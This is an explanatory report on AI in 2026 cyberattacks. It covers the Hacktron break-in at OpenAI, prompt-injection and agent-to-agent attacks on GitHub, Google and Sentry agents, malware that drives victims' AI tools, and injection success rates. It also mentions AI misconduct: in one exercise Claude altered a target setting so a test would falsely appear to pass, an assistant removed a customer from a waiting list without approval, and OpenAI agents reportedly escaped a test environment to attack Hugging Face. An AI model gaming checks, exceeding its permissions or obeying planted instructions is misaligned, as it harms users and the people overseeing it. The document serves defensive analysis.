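# AI Against AI in Cyberattacks: Whether Models Can Be Used to Attack AI-Assisted Systems, and Whether They Help One Another

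## What counts as one AI attacking or helping another?

AI can now be present on both sides of a cyberattack. Attackers use it to search software for flaws and to write code, while the organisations they break into use it to answer customers, sort email and write their own software. This raises the questions of whether someone can use AI models to attack systems that themselves run on AI, and whether AI models help one another in such attacks. Both questions drew wide public attention between July and September 2026, after a break-in at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and an attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. News reports often used the same words for different events, so the terms need careful definition.

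### Models, agents and harnesses

The AI models in this report are large language models, programs trained on text that answer requests and write code. Given some text, a model predicts a likely next token, which is a word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. By itself, the model can only produce text.

To act, a model needs a harness, the software around it that provides tools, memory and instructions. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* explains that the harness retrieves data, runs tools and feeds the results back to the model. If the model's output calls for a web search, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text the model continues from. An AI agent is a model running in such a loop. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, notes that agents can run with little human oversight, adapt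 to results and create subtasks or further agents for complex work.

What an agent can do therefore depends on more than its model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out that the same model can behave very differently depending on its prompts, tools, memory and loop. The United Nations University concludes that testing a model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent, because a strong model can fail at long tasks in a poor harness, and a more modest model can be more dependable in a good harness. Saying that a named model "hacked" a company is also incomplete, because it leaves out the harness, the tools, the permissions and the person who wrote the instructions.

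Agents can also do harm when no attacker is involved. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets a person or program do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or input that makes use of the flaw. A credential is a password, key or token that proves who a user or program is. An intruder with a working credential may not need an exploit, because the system treats the intruder as the rightful user. Agents often hold credentials for their owner's email, files or code, and anyone who can steer such an agent can use those credentials without seeing them.

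A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching anything outside. Developers test agents in sandboxes, but the isolation can fail. Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had started in a test environment without internet access. Developers also rely on safeguards, which are the training, filters, instructions and monitoring meant to stop a model from doing harm.

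### Why a stranger's email can misdirect an assistant

Suppose an assistant has permission to read its owner's inbox and send mail in the owner's name. The owner asks for a summary of the morning's messages. The harness combines the developer's instructions, the owner's request, and the messages into one text. In one of the messages, a stranger advertises a lunch menu and tells the assistant to list it first and mark it urgent. If the model treats this as part of its instructions, the menu will appear at the top of the owner's summary.

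Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI agent will read it, written so that the agent mistakes it for an instruction. They call it indirect when, as here, the attacker has no access to the system and only leaves text for it to process. The lunch menu does no damage, but the assistant can also send email. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a serious version of this attack, in which a malicious email leads the agent to forward confidential messages to the attacker.

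The cause lies in how models process text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it by comparison with an older problem. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. For years, attackers typed SQL commands into web forms, and badly written websites passed them on for the database to carry out. Programmers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which keeps whatever the visitor types in a slot that the database engine never interprets as a command.

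A language model has no such slot. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Ten months later, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) described the same condition in the architecture, where trusted instructions and outside data enter the model as a single sequence and pass through the same layers. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, or mark outside material as data. Both measures make the attack harder, but because they work by shifting what the model is likely to do, they don't give the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

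David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with more privileges than the attacker, who tricks it into acting on their behalf. The label's emphasis on privileges seems right, because in the worst case a successful injection is as bad as handing the attacker the agent's tools. An assistant that can only write summaries can mislead its owner, but if it can also send mail, it can give away the contents of the inbox.

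The same post describes a simple rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then be unable to send anything. The rule makes assistants less convenient, since people want them to read a message and then act on it. It also has to cover more than email. Web searches can bring injected text into an agent's working material too, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate issued jointly with American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies (CISA, 2026).

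Not every attempt works. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that the success rate of prompt injection had fallen over time as training improved, though tests still exposed weaknesses. A lower rate makes any single malicious email less likely to succeed, but it is less reassuring when an attacker can easily try again. David C expects attackers to need several tries and therefore advises defenders to log and investigate failed tool calls.

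### Four situations that headlines run together

In September 2026 CBS News ran a story headlined *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. Claude is the model family of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and the headline suggests that one chatbot overpowered another. A later CBS News headline, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, makes it clearer who did what. The three were researchers at Hacktron, a security firm. Their own account, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), reports that they chose the target and used Claude models to look for a way in, which ran through flaws in image-handling software and a sign-in system. In this case, people used AI to find ordinary software flaws at an AI company. Companies outside the AI industry could have the same flaws, and the remedy is to repair them.

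An AI agent can also manipulate another organisation's agent through text. This requires no conventional software flaw, because the weakness is the missing boundary between instructions and data. Such manipulation counts as one AI attacking another only if the attacker and the target are both agents. Many reports of prompt injection establish only that the target was an agent. For instance, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, but a person can write such text as easily as a model can.

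An attacker can also use several models as tools in one attack without the models interacting. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that malicious actors build AI models into their operations to automate reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) and to develop attack tools. An attacker may use one model for reconnaissance and another to develop the tools, and carry the results across by hand.

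Software can also pass work between agents. Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, describes the "swarms" in popular coding products as a main loop that breaks a job into steps and sends each step to a secondary loop with a narrower prompt. Newport thinks "prompt management strategy" is a better name than "swarm". The agents pass work to one another only because a designer arranged it, so such a product is not evidence that agents cooperate of their own accord.

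That leaves agents that help one another without being told to, as is claimed to have happened with OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. On 1 September, after fuller accounts had come out, Newport added a correction saying that the description of ordinary swarms did not fit that case. To establish unprompted help, an investigator has to show that nobody had set the agents up to work together and that one agent's output changed what another did. Contact alone is not enough, and reports differ on whether all the agents in contact took part in the attack. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* described roughly 1,200 agents dividing up the hack, while the independent investigators, according to Tuquero, counted around 1,200 agents exchanging messages and around 700 involved in the attack.

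"Help" here refers only to an effect and doesn't imply friendship or loyalty between programs. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University whom Tuquero interviewed, rejects sentience as an explanation for agents that go wrong. He points to training that makes models follow instructions even when these conflict with other expectations.

A single attack can combine these situations. Someone could use several models and have one of them write text to misdirect the victim's agent. Each situation is still worth considering separately, because a defense against one may not work against another. Repairing a server does not prevent prompt injection, and limiting an email assistant's permissions does not stop agents in a laboratory from passing notes to each other.

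### How far each kind of evidence goes

Published evidence on these questions comes in five grades, ordered from actual harm to unsupported claims: confirmed incidents, authorised tests on live systems, controlled experiments, demonstrations and assertions. A higher grade is not always more useful, since an experiment can settle a question about causes that an incident leaves open.

A confirmed incident is an attack on a real victim that the victim, the responsible party or an investigator has documented from records. It proves that this kind of attack can happen against real defences. The attack on Hugging Face is unusually well documented. Hugging Face published a 23-page report, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI published its own report and engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The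 research organisations METR and Redwood Research added a 91-page analysis.

Even so, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Outside investigators often depend on the company under investigation for access, and they can confirm only what that access lets them see. One incident, however well documented, also can't establish how common such incidents are or what would have happened without AI.

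Attempted attacks should be counted separately from successful ones. For prompt injection, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes between the presence of an injected instruction and an agent's obedience to it. The websites that Zscaler found are confirmed attempts. Surveys such as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which studies how common injected instructions are on the real web, can show how likely an agent is to encounter one, but a count of planted instructions doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded.

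In an authorised test on a live system, the owner permits outsiders to attack a service in real use. A success shows that there was a way in on that date, through whatever defences were running. It does not show that a criminal had found the same way in or that other companies have the same weakness, and testers normally stop before doing the damage a criminal would do. Permission can also be partial. OpenAI paid Hacktron a reward, but stated that its bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, explicitly excluded testing against the forum where the break-in began. The result is still real, but only part of the test was authorised.

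Controlled experiments give up realism to make comparisons possible. Researchers hold the task, target and harness fixed, change one thing, and count how often the attack succeeds. This is the best way to measure uplift, which is the difference between what the same attacker achieves with and without AI. The results hold for the models, harnesses and attacks tested, but may not carry over to a newer model or to a company whose staff notice the intrusion and respond.

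A demonstration shows that an attack is possible at least once, under conditions the demonstrator chose. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Such a demonstration is reason enough for a defender to check for the same weakness, but it does not give a success rate and may not disclose how many attempts failed. The four attacks in ten days may reflect the number of researchers looking as much as the weakness of the agents.

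Assertions are statements made without evidence an outsider can check, such as forecasts, vendors' warnings and many official descriptions of trends. Some come from people with excellent information. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a reasonable prediction when he told Tuquero that "a lot more things will be hacked", but it is not evidence that the hacks have occurred.

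Assertions also appear in records that seem more reliable. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor that labels reports as incidents or hazards, which roughly correspond to actual and possible harm. The entry's summary, which is marked as AI-generated, states that data thefts had already occurred. That statement remains an assertion until a victim or an investigator confirms the thefts, whatever label the monitor gives the entry.

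## How much did Claude do in the 2026 break-in at OpenAI?

On 25 July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, took control of OpenAI's public help forum. From there they took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through one of these they reached an internal source code repository. They used two versions of Claude in the attack. Claude found one of the two flaws and wrote the exploit for it, while people chose the target, found the other flaw and saw how to combine the two. Claude's part was important, but narrower than CBS News suggested on 18 September, when it wrote that the researchers had used Claude to "hack OpenAI's ChatGPT tool". CBS also connected the case with concern about how vulnerable leading language models are to cyberattacks.

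### From the help forum to internal code

Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, who sign their account of the break-in as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, had spent some months looking for weaknesses at leading AI companies. They knew OpenAI's services well enough to suspect that the forum could give them access to the rest. The forum runs on Discourse, another company's software, but visitors can sign in with their OpenAI account. Single sign-on of this kind is convenient, but an intruder who controls the least protected service may be able to use its visitors' logins elsewhere.

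On 23 July the researchers began examining how the forum handled uploaded pictures. The forum passed some of them to an image-processing library with a memory flaw, which let an attacker run code on the server by uploading a specially made picture. The library's developers had corrected the code the year before, but as rootxharsh and colleagues explain, they had not documented the change as a security fix, and the forum still ran a version without it. By early morning on 25 July, Hacktron had a working exploit and administrator's control of the forum.

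The second weakness was in OpenAI's own sign-on system, which let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in there, including OpenAI employees. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. According to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026), one employee's Codex was connected to the company's area on GitHub, a service where developers store and share code.

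Hacktron sent its first report to OpenAI's bounty programme that same morning, then went further to show how much the flaws exposed. To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers told the employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request, a proposed change that others can review before accepting it. They stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC, and OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report. Discourse had a fix ready two days later and added a sandbox for image processing. On 1 September OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 for the sign-on flaw alone, since its programme did not cover the forum.

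Press reports differ on how many employees the break-in affected. CBS News and Bradbury describe access to one employee's account, while The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) refers to several. Both descriptions fit Hacktron's own post, which says the researchers compromised several accounts and used one employee's Codex for the proof.

The post also says that going from initial discovery to repository access took under 72 hours, a figure CBS News repeated. That excludes the earlier work of learning how OpenAI's services fitted together. A team starting with no knowledge of the company would probably have needed longer, even with the same model.

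### What the two versions of Claude contributed

Once the researchers had decided to focus on the picture uploads, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the forum software and asked it to inspect the image library for security problems. It found that the fix was missing. Trent (2026) reports in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* that Opus 4.8 could write an exploit that worked with a standard memory protection switched off, but across several sessions it could not write one that worked reliably against the forum's normal set-up.

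Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July. The researchers gave it the same problem in a fresh session, and by Trent's account it had a first working exploit in about three hours. They adapted the exploit to the type of machine that Discourse uses, and by the next morning they were inside the forum.

This is close to a fair comparison of the two versions, because the people, the flaw and the target stayed the same. But it is only one case, and Opus 5 started with a known flaw and a test environment the researchers had ready, both of which Opus 4.8 had lacked. Opus 5 also did better in larger tests. MindFort's *How good is Opus 5 for cybersecurity* cites an evaluation on the Firefox browser in which Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 131 of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 22.

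Anthropic did not intend Opus 5 to write exploits. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reported at the release that Anthropic had blocked exploit generation in the model, and that the model remained well behind Mythos 5, the company's strongest system for security work, at turning flaws into exploits. Hacktron still had its exploit within hours. This kind of safeguard may fail against three specialists who know what they want, even if it stops casual users.

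The rest of the chain came from people. Trent credits the researchers with finding the sign-on weakness, and their own post describes the plan as theirs, saying they looked for a flaw in the forum because they already expected its login system to lead further. The Hacker News wrote that the researchers used Opus 5 "to chain two flaws", which readers could easily misread as saying that the model planned the route.

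Trent argues that Claude was not the main cause of the breach. Any other service that relied on the same login would have opened the same accounts once an intruder controlled it, so OpenAI was exposed even without this exploit. Trent is right about the exposure but understates the exploit's role. The sign-on flaw was of no use until someone controlled a connected service, and the researchers had no dependable way to do that with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 gave them one overnight. They might well have written the exploit by hand eventually, since their firm had been publishing work of this kind since 2022. Trent thinks such a job used to take a specialist weeks, which is plausible, but nobody compared Claude's time with a specialist's.

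### The same firm's browser exercise in the spring

Hacktron had tried something similar three months earlier and recorded the human effort in more detail. Its *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (15 April 2026) describes an attempt to have Claude Opus 4.6 attack an outdated browser engine. Many desktop programs contain a copy of the engine behind Google's Chrome browser, and their makers are often slow to update it. The copy in the chat program Discord was nine major versions behind, so its flaws were already public. The model's task was to turn them into a working attack.

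It succeeded after a week, 1,765 requests, $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of Pedhapati's time. The exploit opened the computer's calculator, a standard, harmless way to show that an attacker could have run any program. The demonstration took place on the researcher's own machine, and a real attacker would have needed one more flaw to deliver the exploit to a Discord user.

Pedhapati spent his 20 hours watching for sessions that were making no progress, ending them and suggesting more promising directions, rather than writing code or teaching the model how browsers work. The model tried 27 approaches that failed. It guessed at facts it could have checked, and in long sessions it lost track of what it had already tried. At one point it changed a setting in the target so that the test would appear to succeed. After enough wasted sessions, Pedhapati chose one of the known flaws for the model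 instead of letting it choose. When it got stuck on something he did not understand either, he had to learn about it before he could help.

Comparing the exercise with the July break-in suggests that the human share of exploit writing was shrinking quickly. In April an expert had to steer the model for a week, and in July a newer model solved its problem within hours. However, the two tasks were different, and one may have been harder, because the browser exploit had to combine two flaws and get past a layer of protection designed to contain such attacks. Hacktron also did not publish how many hours its staff spent guiding Claude in July, so there is no figure to compare with the 20 hours.

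A repeat of the browser test is a closer match. In July, Pedhapati gave a similar task to newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. Sol Ultra completed an exploit against a recent version of Chrome with what he calls "limited nudges", and he describes the change from Opus 4.6 as a huge jump. "Limited" is his impression, and he gives no count. But the same person judged both runs, and the second model came from a different company, so the improvement was not unique to Claude.

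People still did a good deal of the work themselves in July. They decided that a help forum was worth attacking and recognised that controlling it would matter because of the login system. In an April post, Hacktron predicted that such expertise would continue to matter, and that small, capable teams would gain the most from better models because one skilled person can supervise several sessions at once. Three skilled people carried out the OpenAI break-in, which fits that prediction.

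### Hacktron's interest and OpenAI's response

Hacktron profits from attention to this kind of story, so it has reason to make unpatched software look dangerous and AI-assisted testing look effective. It sells a service that reviews companies' code for vulnerabilities, and its April post ends with a line advertising it. In its September post about the OpenAI break-in, it invites companies with the same image-library problem to get in touch.

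The main facts have support beyond Hacktron's word. OpenAI fixed its flaw and paid for the report, and Discourse published a security advisory about the forum software. Neither company could confirm how the work was divided between the researchers and Claude, so only Hacktron's account supports the claims that Opus 4.8 failed and Opus 5 quickly succeeded. Hacktron's record on this point is fairly good, since its April post spends many paragraphs on what the model could not do.

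On 2 November OpenAI announced a round of security testing in which researchers from another firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's own models against its defences. It also raised its highest bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That maximum is far above $6,500, though not every serious flaw would earn it. Trent had complained in September that the payment was tiny beside what a criminal buyer might have offered for the same access.

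Four days after the Cathedral announcement, OpenAI made Hacktron a partner as well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) describes the job as checking whether OpenAI's systems stay secure when they interact with outside services. The July break-in went through a connection to an outside service. The partnership suggests that OpenAI took the finding seriously. It also gives Hacktron a financial reason, from November onwards, to stay on good terms with the company it broke into.

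### Attacking an AI company is different from attacking its model

Attackers can target an AI company's servers, staff accounts and source code, as they could at any company, without attacking its models. Attacking a model means manipulating its behaviour, for instance through prompt injection, or copying or altering its parameters. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since an intruder who gets far enough into the company might reach the parameters. Hacktron demonstrated access to accounts and a code repository, and did not need to defeat ChatGPT's model to get either.

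"ChatGPT" can mean either the model people talk to or the service on which they hold accounts. Hacktron broke into ChatGPT accounts, so the CBS News headline is defensible if it refers to the service. The article's opening reference to the vulnerability of language models is harder to defend, since neither flaw was in a model. Hacktron then traced the image library through products from Slack, Meta and others. According to Trent, that wider campaign cost under $3,000 in model fees, and only the shopping platform Shopify noticed the thousands of malformed pictures the researchers sent.

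AI on the victim's side did matter in another way. It greatly extended what the intruders could do once they had the employee's account, though it did not let them in. The employee's coding agent had standing access to OpenAI's repository, so whoever held the account could use the agent to act there too. If the employee had used ChatGPT only for conversation, the intruders would have found a history of chats. Other employees could have connected their accounts to Slack or email, and Hacktron lists both among the services it might have reached. Any defence should therefore include limits on such connections.

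Codex worked as its designers intended when it carried out a request sent through its owner's account. The researchers did not need prompt injection, because the sign-on flaw already let them act as the owner.

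## Can one AI agent turn another against its owner?

In controlled experiments, AI models have written text that turned other AI agents against their owners. There is less evidence of this outside the laboratory. In the clearest real case with AI apparently on both sides, the attacker tried four times to misdirect AI agents and failed each time. Other attackers have stolen data through their victims' AI tools, but as far as anyone has shown, the instructions to those tools came from people or ordinary malware.

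Most of the public cases come from GitHub. Many software projects there use AI agents to sort bug reports or review proposed changes, so a stranger with a free account can put text in front of an agent that has real permissions. The projects' records are also largely public, so outsiders can reconstruct what happened, which they couldn't do for an attack on a company's private email assistant.

### Strangers writing to agents on GitHub

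Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw looked for weaknesses in the automated jobs that public projects run when someone reports a bug or proposes a change. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, counted at least seven targets, including projects run by Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection for such jobs.

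The account described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) also called it autonomous. In *Hackerbot-Claw*, Cohen (2026) concluded from the account's records that a person had chosen the targets and the kinds of attack, and had used a language model to carry them out. The pace suggests automation, since in one case only 11 seconds passed between copying a project and uploading a change. But someone had started ten of the account's 69 recorded runs by hand, in sessions during two regular periods of the day. A prepared script could have been just as fast, so the speed doesn't prove that a model took part, and only the account's own description identifies the model as Claude.

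Two of the four attempts on AI agents targeted ambient-code/platform, a project that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to review changes. The attacker submitted a replacement for the agent's standing instructions that told it to make unauthorised changes and post a false approval. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did neither and flagged the attempt within 82 seconds. A subtler version 12 minutes later also failed. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, describe the other two attempts, which targeted a Claude-based agent that sorts Datadog's bug reports. It ignored the planted instructions both times.

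Four failures are weak evidence about the success rate, because an attack that works one time in three would still fail four times in a row about a fifth of the time. Even a successful attack on the agent at ambient-code would probably have produced nothing worse than a misleading comment, since, according to Sharma, the agent's settings let it read changes and post comments but not write files.

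The attacker did much better by exploiting conventional flaws. Sharma gives two counts of the projects on which it ran its own code, at least four and at least six. One of them was Datadog, where it ran code less than two hours before its first message to the bug-sorting agent failed. Datadog's other controls kept it from reaching secrets or the main copy of the code. The worst damage was at Trivy, a widely used security scanner from Aqua Security. There the attacker stole a credential, deleted 97 releases and published a tampered extension for a code editor without having to mislead an AI agent.

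Earlier the same month, another bug-sorting agent had probably given an attacker a way into Cline, an AI coding tool with millions of users. From December 2025, Cline's developers let the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, run commands and read bug reports from anyone with a GitHub account. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes how an attacker could use a planted instruction to get from this agent to the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. In tests on a copy of the project, the agent followed the instruction every time.

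The researcher reported the problem on 1 January, got no substantive answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February an unknown attacker used the credential that was still valid to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

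Cline has confirmed the unauthorised release, but the role of the bug-sorting agent is less certain. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and the account that LWN relays both treat it as established that the intruder used the same flaw. The researcher who found the flaw calls the agent the most obvious path but not a proven one. That caution seems right, although no other explanation has much support. If a piece of text did mislead the agent, nobody has shown whether a person or a model wrote it.

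### Malware that gives orders to the victim's AI tools

The tampered Trivy extension reused a method from August 2025. That month, an attacker stole the credential for publishing Nx, a set of tools that programmers use to build software, and released malicious versions. The malware, called "s1ngularity", copied passwords and tokens from the machines of people who installed it. It also checked whether they had an AI coding tool, such as Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q, and if so told the tool to search the machine for sensitive files. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* describes this as one of the first documented cases of malware using developers' AI tools in this way.

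The malware itself was an ordinary script, so the only AI involved was the victim's own tool. Because the malware was already running on the victim's machine, it could start the tool directly, much as the owner would, without hiding instructions in an email or a web page. The tool let the intruder do more after getting in, as the employee's coding agent did in the break-in at OpenAI.

This use of the victims' AI tools worked poorly. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, which draws on data from more than a thousand of the victims, is unusual in measuring what the tools contributed. About half of the victims had such a tool installed. Claude refused the request in almost a quarter of its interactions. Gemini refused less often, but its default limits on which folders it could read stopped almost another quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned a dozen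 or so harmless files. Overall, the tools delivered data to the attacker in under a quarter of cases.

Even a successful search usually found little of value. Among the 20,000 files that leaked this way, Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct, working secrets. The attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000, so the conventional part of the malware did most of the damage, although the two counts are not exactly comparable. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to publish over 6,700 private repositories. The attacker also reworded the instructions to the AI tools between versions, and the wording affected how often the tools refused. Someone who studied the results might therefore do better in a later attempt.

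There is no sign that the Trivy extension succeeded in turning AI tools against their owners. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious software, confirms that the extension tried to run several AI tools and have them gather sensitive information and publish it in a GitHub repository. Cohen looked in early March 2026 and found no public repositories of the kind the extension would have created. Perhaps nobody installed the relevant version, or the data left by another route.

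*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing tools to attack AI agents through planted text. Together with the websites on which Zscaler found hidden payment instructions, this is good evidence that criminals think the method is worth some effort, though tools still in development don't show that any theft has taken place.

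### One agent calling another at Google

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a research demonstration in which the company Pillar Security found a weakness in Google's public repository, reproduced it in its own test project and reported it to Google. In August 2026, *«Агент против агента»* ("Agent against agent"; Antipov, 2026) reported this to Russian readers as a case of an AI bot deceiving another bot and almost hacking a Google repository, though there was no hostile attacker.

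The repository holds Google's Agent Development Kit, software that developers use to build agents. Google ran two kinds of agent there. A public-facing agent read proposed changes from strangers and could label or comment on them. A more powerful agent started only when a trusted member of the project called it in a comment. This separation failed because the public-facing agent posted from an account with trusted status. A stranger's text could therefore lead it to post a comment that started the powerful agent with the stranger's instructions.

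Lisichkin calls this the first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production system. Google was running these agents on a live project, so the weakness was real-world, but the exploitation took place in Pillar's copy. Both agents were on the defender's side, and a person wrote the text that misled them. The first attempts had no effect on the model, and Lisichkin gives no success rate for the later ones.

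In the first demonstration, the researcher obtained the powerful agent's credential. With it, an attacker could have edited other people's comments and made a malicious change look as if a reviewer had approved it. Google declined to pay a reward, saying that a person would still have had to accept the change. A second report, three days after the first, concerned a newer pair of agents linked in the same way. The potential harm was greater because an attacker could have stolen longer-lasting credentials, one of which Google confirmed gave access to some of its cloud AI services. Google again pointed to a further safeguard, an internal review that an intruder's changes would have had to pass before the code was published. It had removed the newer agents' automation by 2 July and confirmed a fix on 21 July.

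Google's objection is reasonable for the published code, but a stolen cloud credential can be useful to an intruder even if nobody accepts a change. Outsiders had begun testing the public-facing agent before Pillar's report. One had got it to repeat planted text, and Lisichkin sent Google a log of other attempts. None of these is known to have reached the powerful agent. The OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) has "attack" in its title, but its summary correctly attributes the discovery to researchers.

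### Why a message from a trusted agent gets less scrutiny

Google's safeguard checked which account had posted a comment. This is a fair test of who is giving an order when the account belongs to a human member of the project, but a poor one when it belongs to an agent that reads strangers' messages, because a trusted agent can post content that came from someone else. The powerful agent received what looked like a colleague's request, and the check could not trace it back to the stranger.

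An agent can also hide the origin of a message by summarising it. In August 2026 the start-up Tenet examined agents connected to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Sentry's own agent, Seer, analyses the errors, and coding agents such as Cursor can ask it for help. According to SC Media, Tenet's researchers found that Seer could read an error report containing an attacker's text and return the attacker's proposed fix as its own finding. Cursor then relied on the finding and ran a malicious program. A filter that looks for commands in outside data might well have missed this, since Cursor received an analysis from a service its owner had chosen to connect. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* notes that Tenet's attacks were all controlled laboratory tests.

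In October, *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) described similar work by the security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin. The title means roughly "AI agents have learned to infect one another with commands through trusted MCP connections". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and other standards let agents exchange messages. Mohiuddin demonstrated chains in which a malicious instruction enters one component and is passed on as an ordinary task. The receiving component may check an internal request less strictly than outside input, and it may hold credentials that the first component lacked. The attack can work even when each component is doing its normal job.

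Mohiuddin described an instruction moving along connections that developers had already built, which is narrower than what "infect" suggests, something that copies itself from agent to agent. The two software flaws named in the article are conventional errors in the programs that connect agents to other systems. Google rated the one in its own product at 8 on a ten-point severity scale and has fixed it, while the other, in a product from the security company Rapid7, scored 2.7. The work is good evidence that such routes exist, but Antipov reports no success rates, so defenders can't learn from it how often an instruction would get through.

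An AI agent can act on a request it shouldn't trust even when no second agent is involved. In one of four attacks that Constantin described in July 2026, Manifold Security found that any other extension in the browser could start one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and have it read the user's email, documents and calendar. The assistant treated the request as the user's own. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking. The attacker here would be an ordinary program, and the remedy is a standard check on where a request comes from.

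Developers have a practical reason to check internal messages less closely. They connect agents so that work can pass between them without a person approving each step, and treating every message as hostile would remove much of the benefit. Still, the rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing makes sense here too. The restriction would have to follow the text through every summary and handover. In Google's repository, the powerful agent would then have started with almost no permissions, because the text came from a stranger.

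### How often planted instructions work in tests

Success rates vary widely with the target, the attack and the number of tries. One of the highest recent figures comes from Tenet, which told SecurityWeek that one of its attacks on agents reading security logs worked 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code. If Tenet made exactly ten attempts, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 56%. Tenet also chose an attack it had designed for this situation, so the figure doesn't measure how vulnerable Claude Code is in general.

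Anthropic's own tests give lower rates for a single try. Hamsen and colleagues quote them from the company's system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. An attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. The chance was 58.4% within ten attempts against Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model.

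To compare these figures, assume that each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, so the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A single attempt would then succeed about 0.24% of the time against Opus 4.6, 0.5% against Sonnet 4.5 and 8.4% against Haiku 4.5. With ten attempts, the attacker would have a 2.4% chance against Opus 4.6 and about 5% against Sonnet 4.5, compared with 58.4% for Haiku 4.5. A company that saves money by using the smallest model to deal with strangers may therefore be taking on a good deal of risk.

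But real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If a few easy tasks account for most of the successes, the average chance on the first try is higher than this calculation gives. Even when the average success rate is low, a particular attack may work reliably once someone has found it. For example, Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction in every test on the copy of Cline's project.

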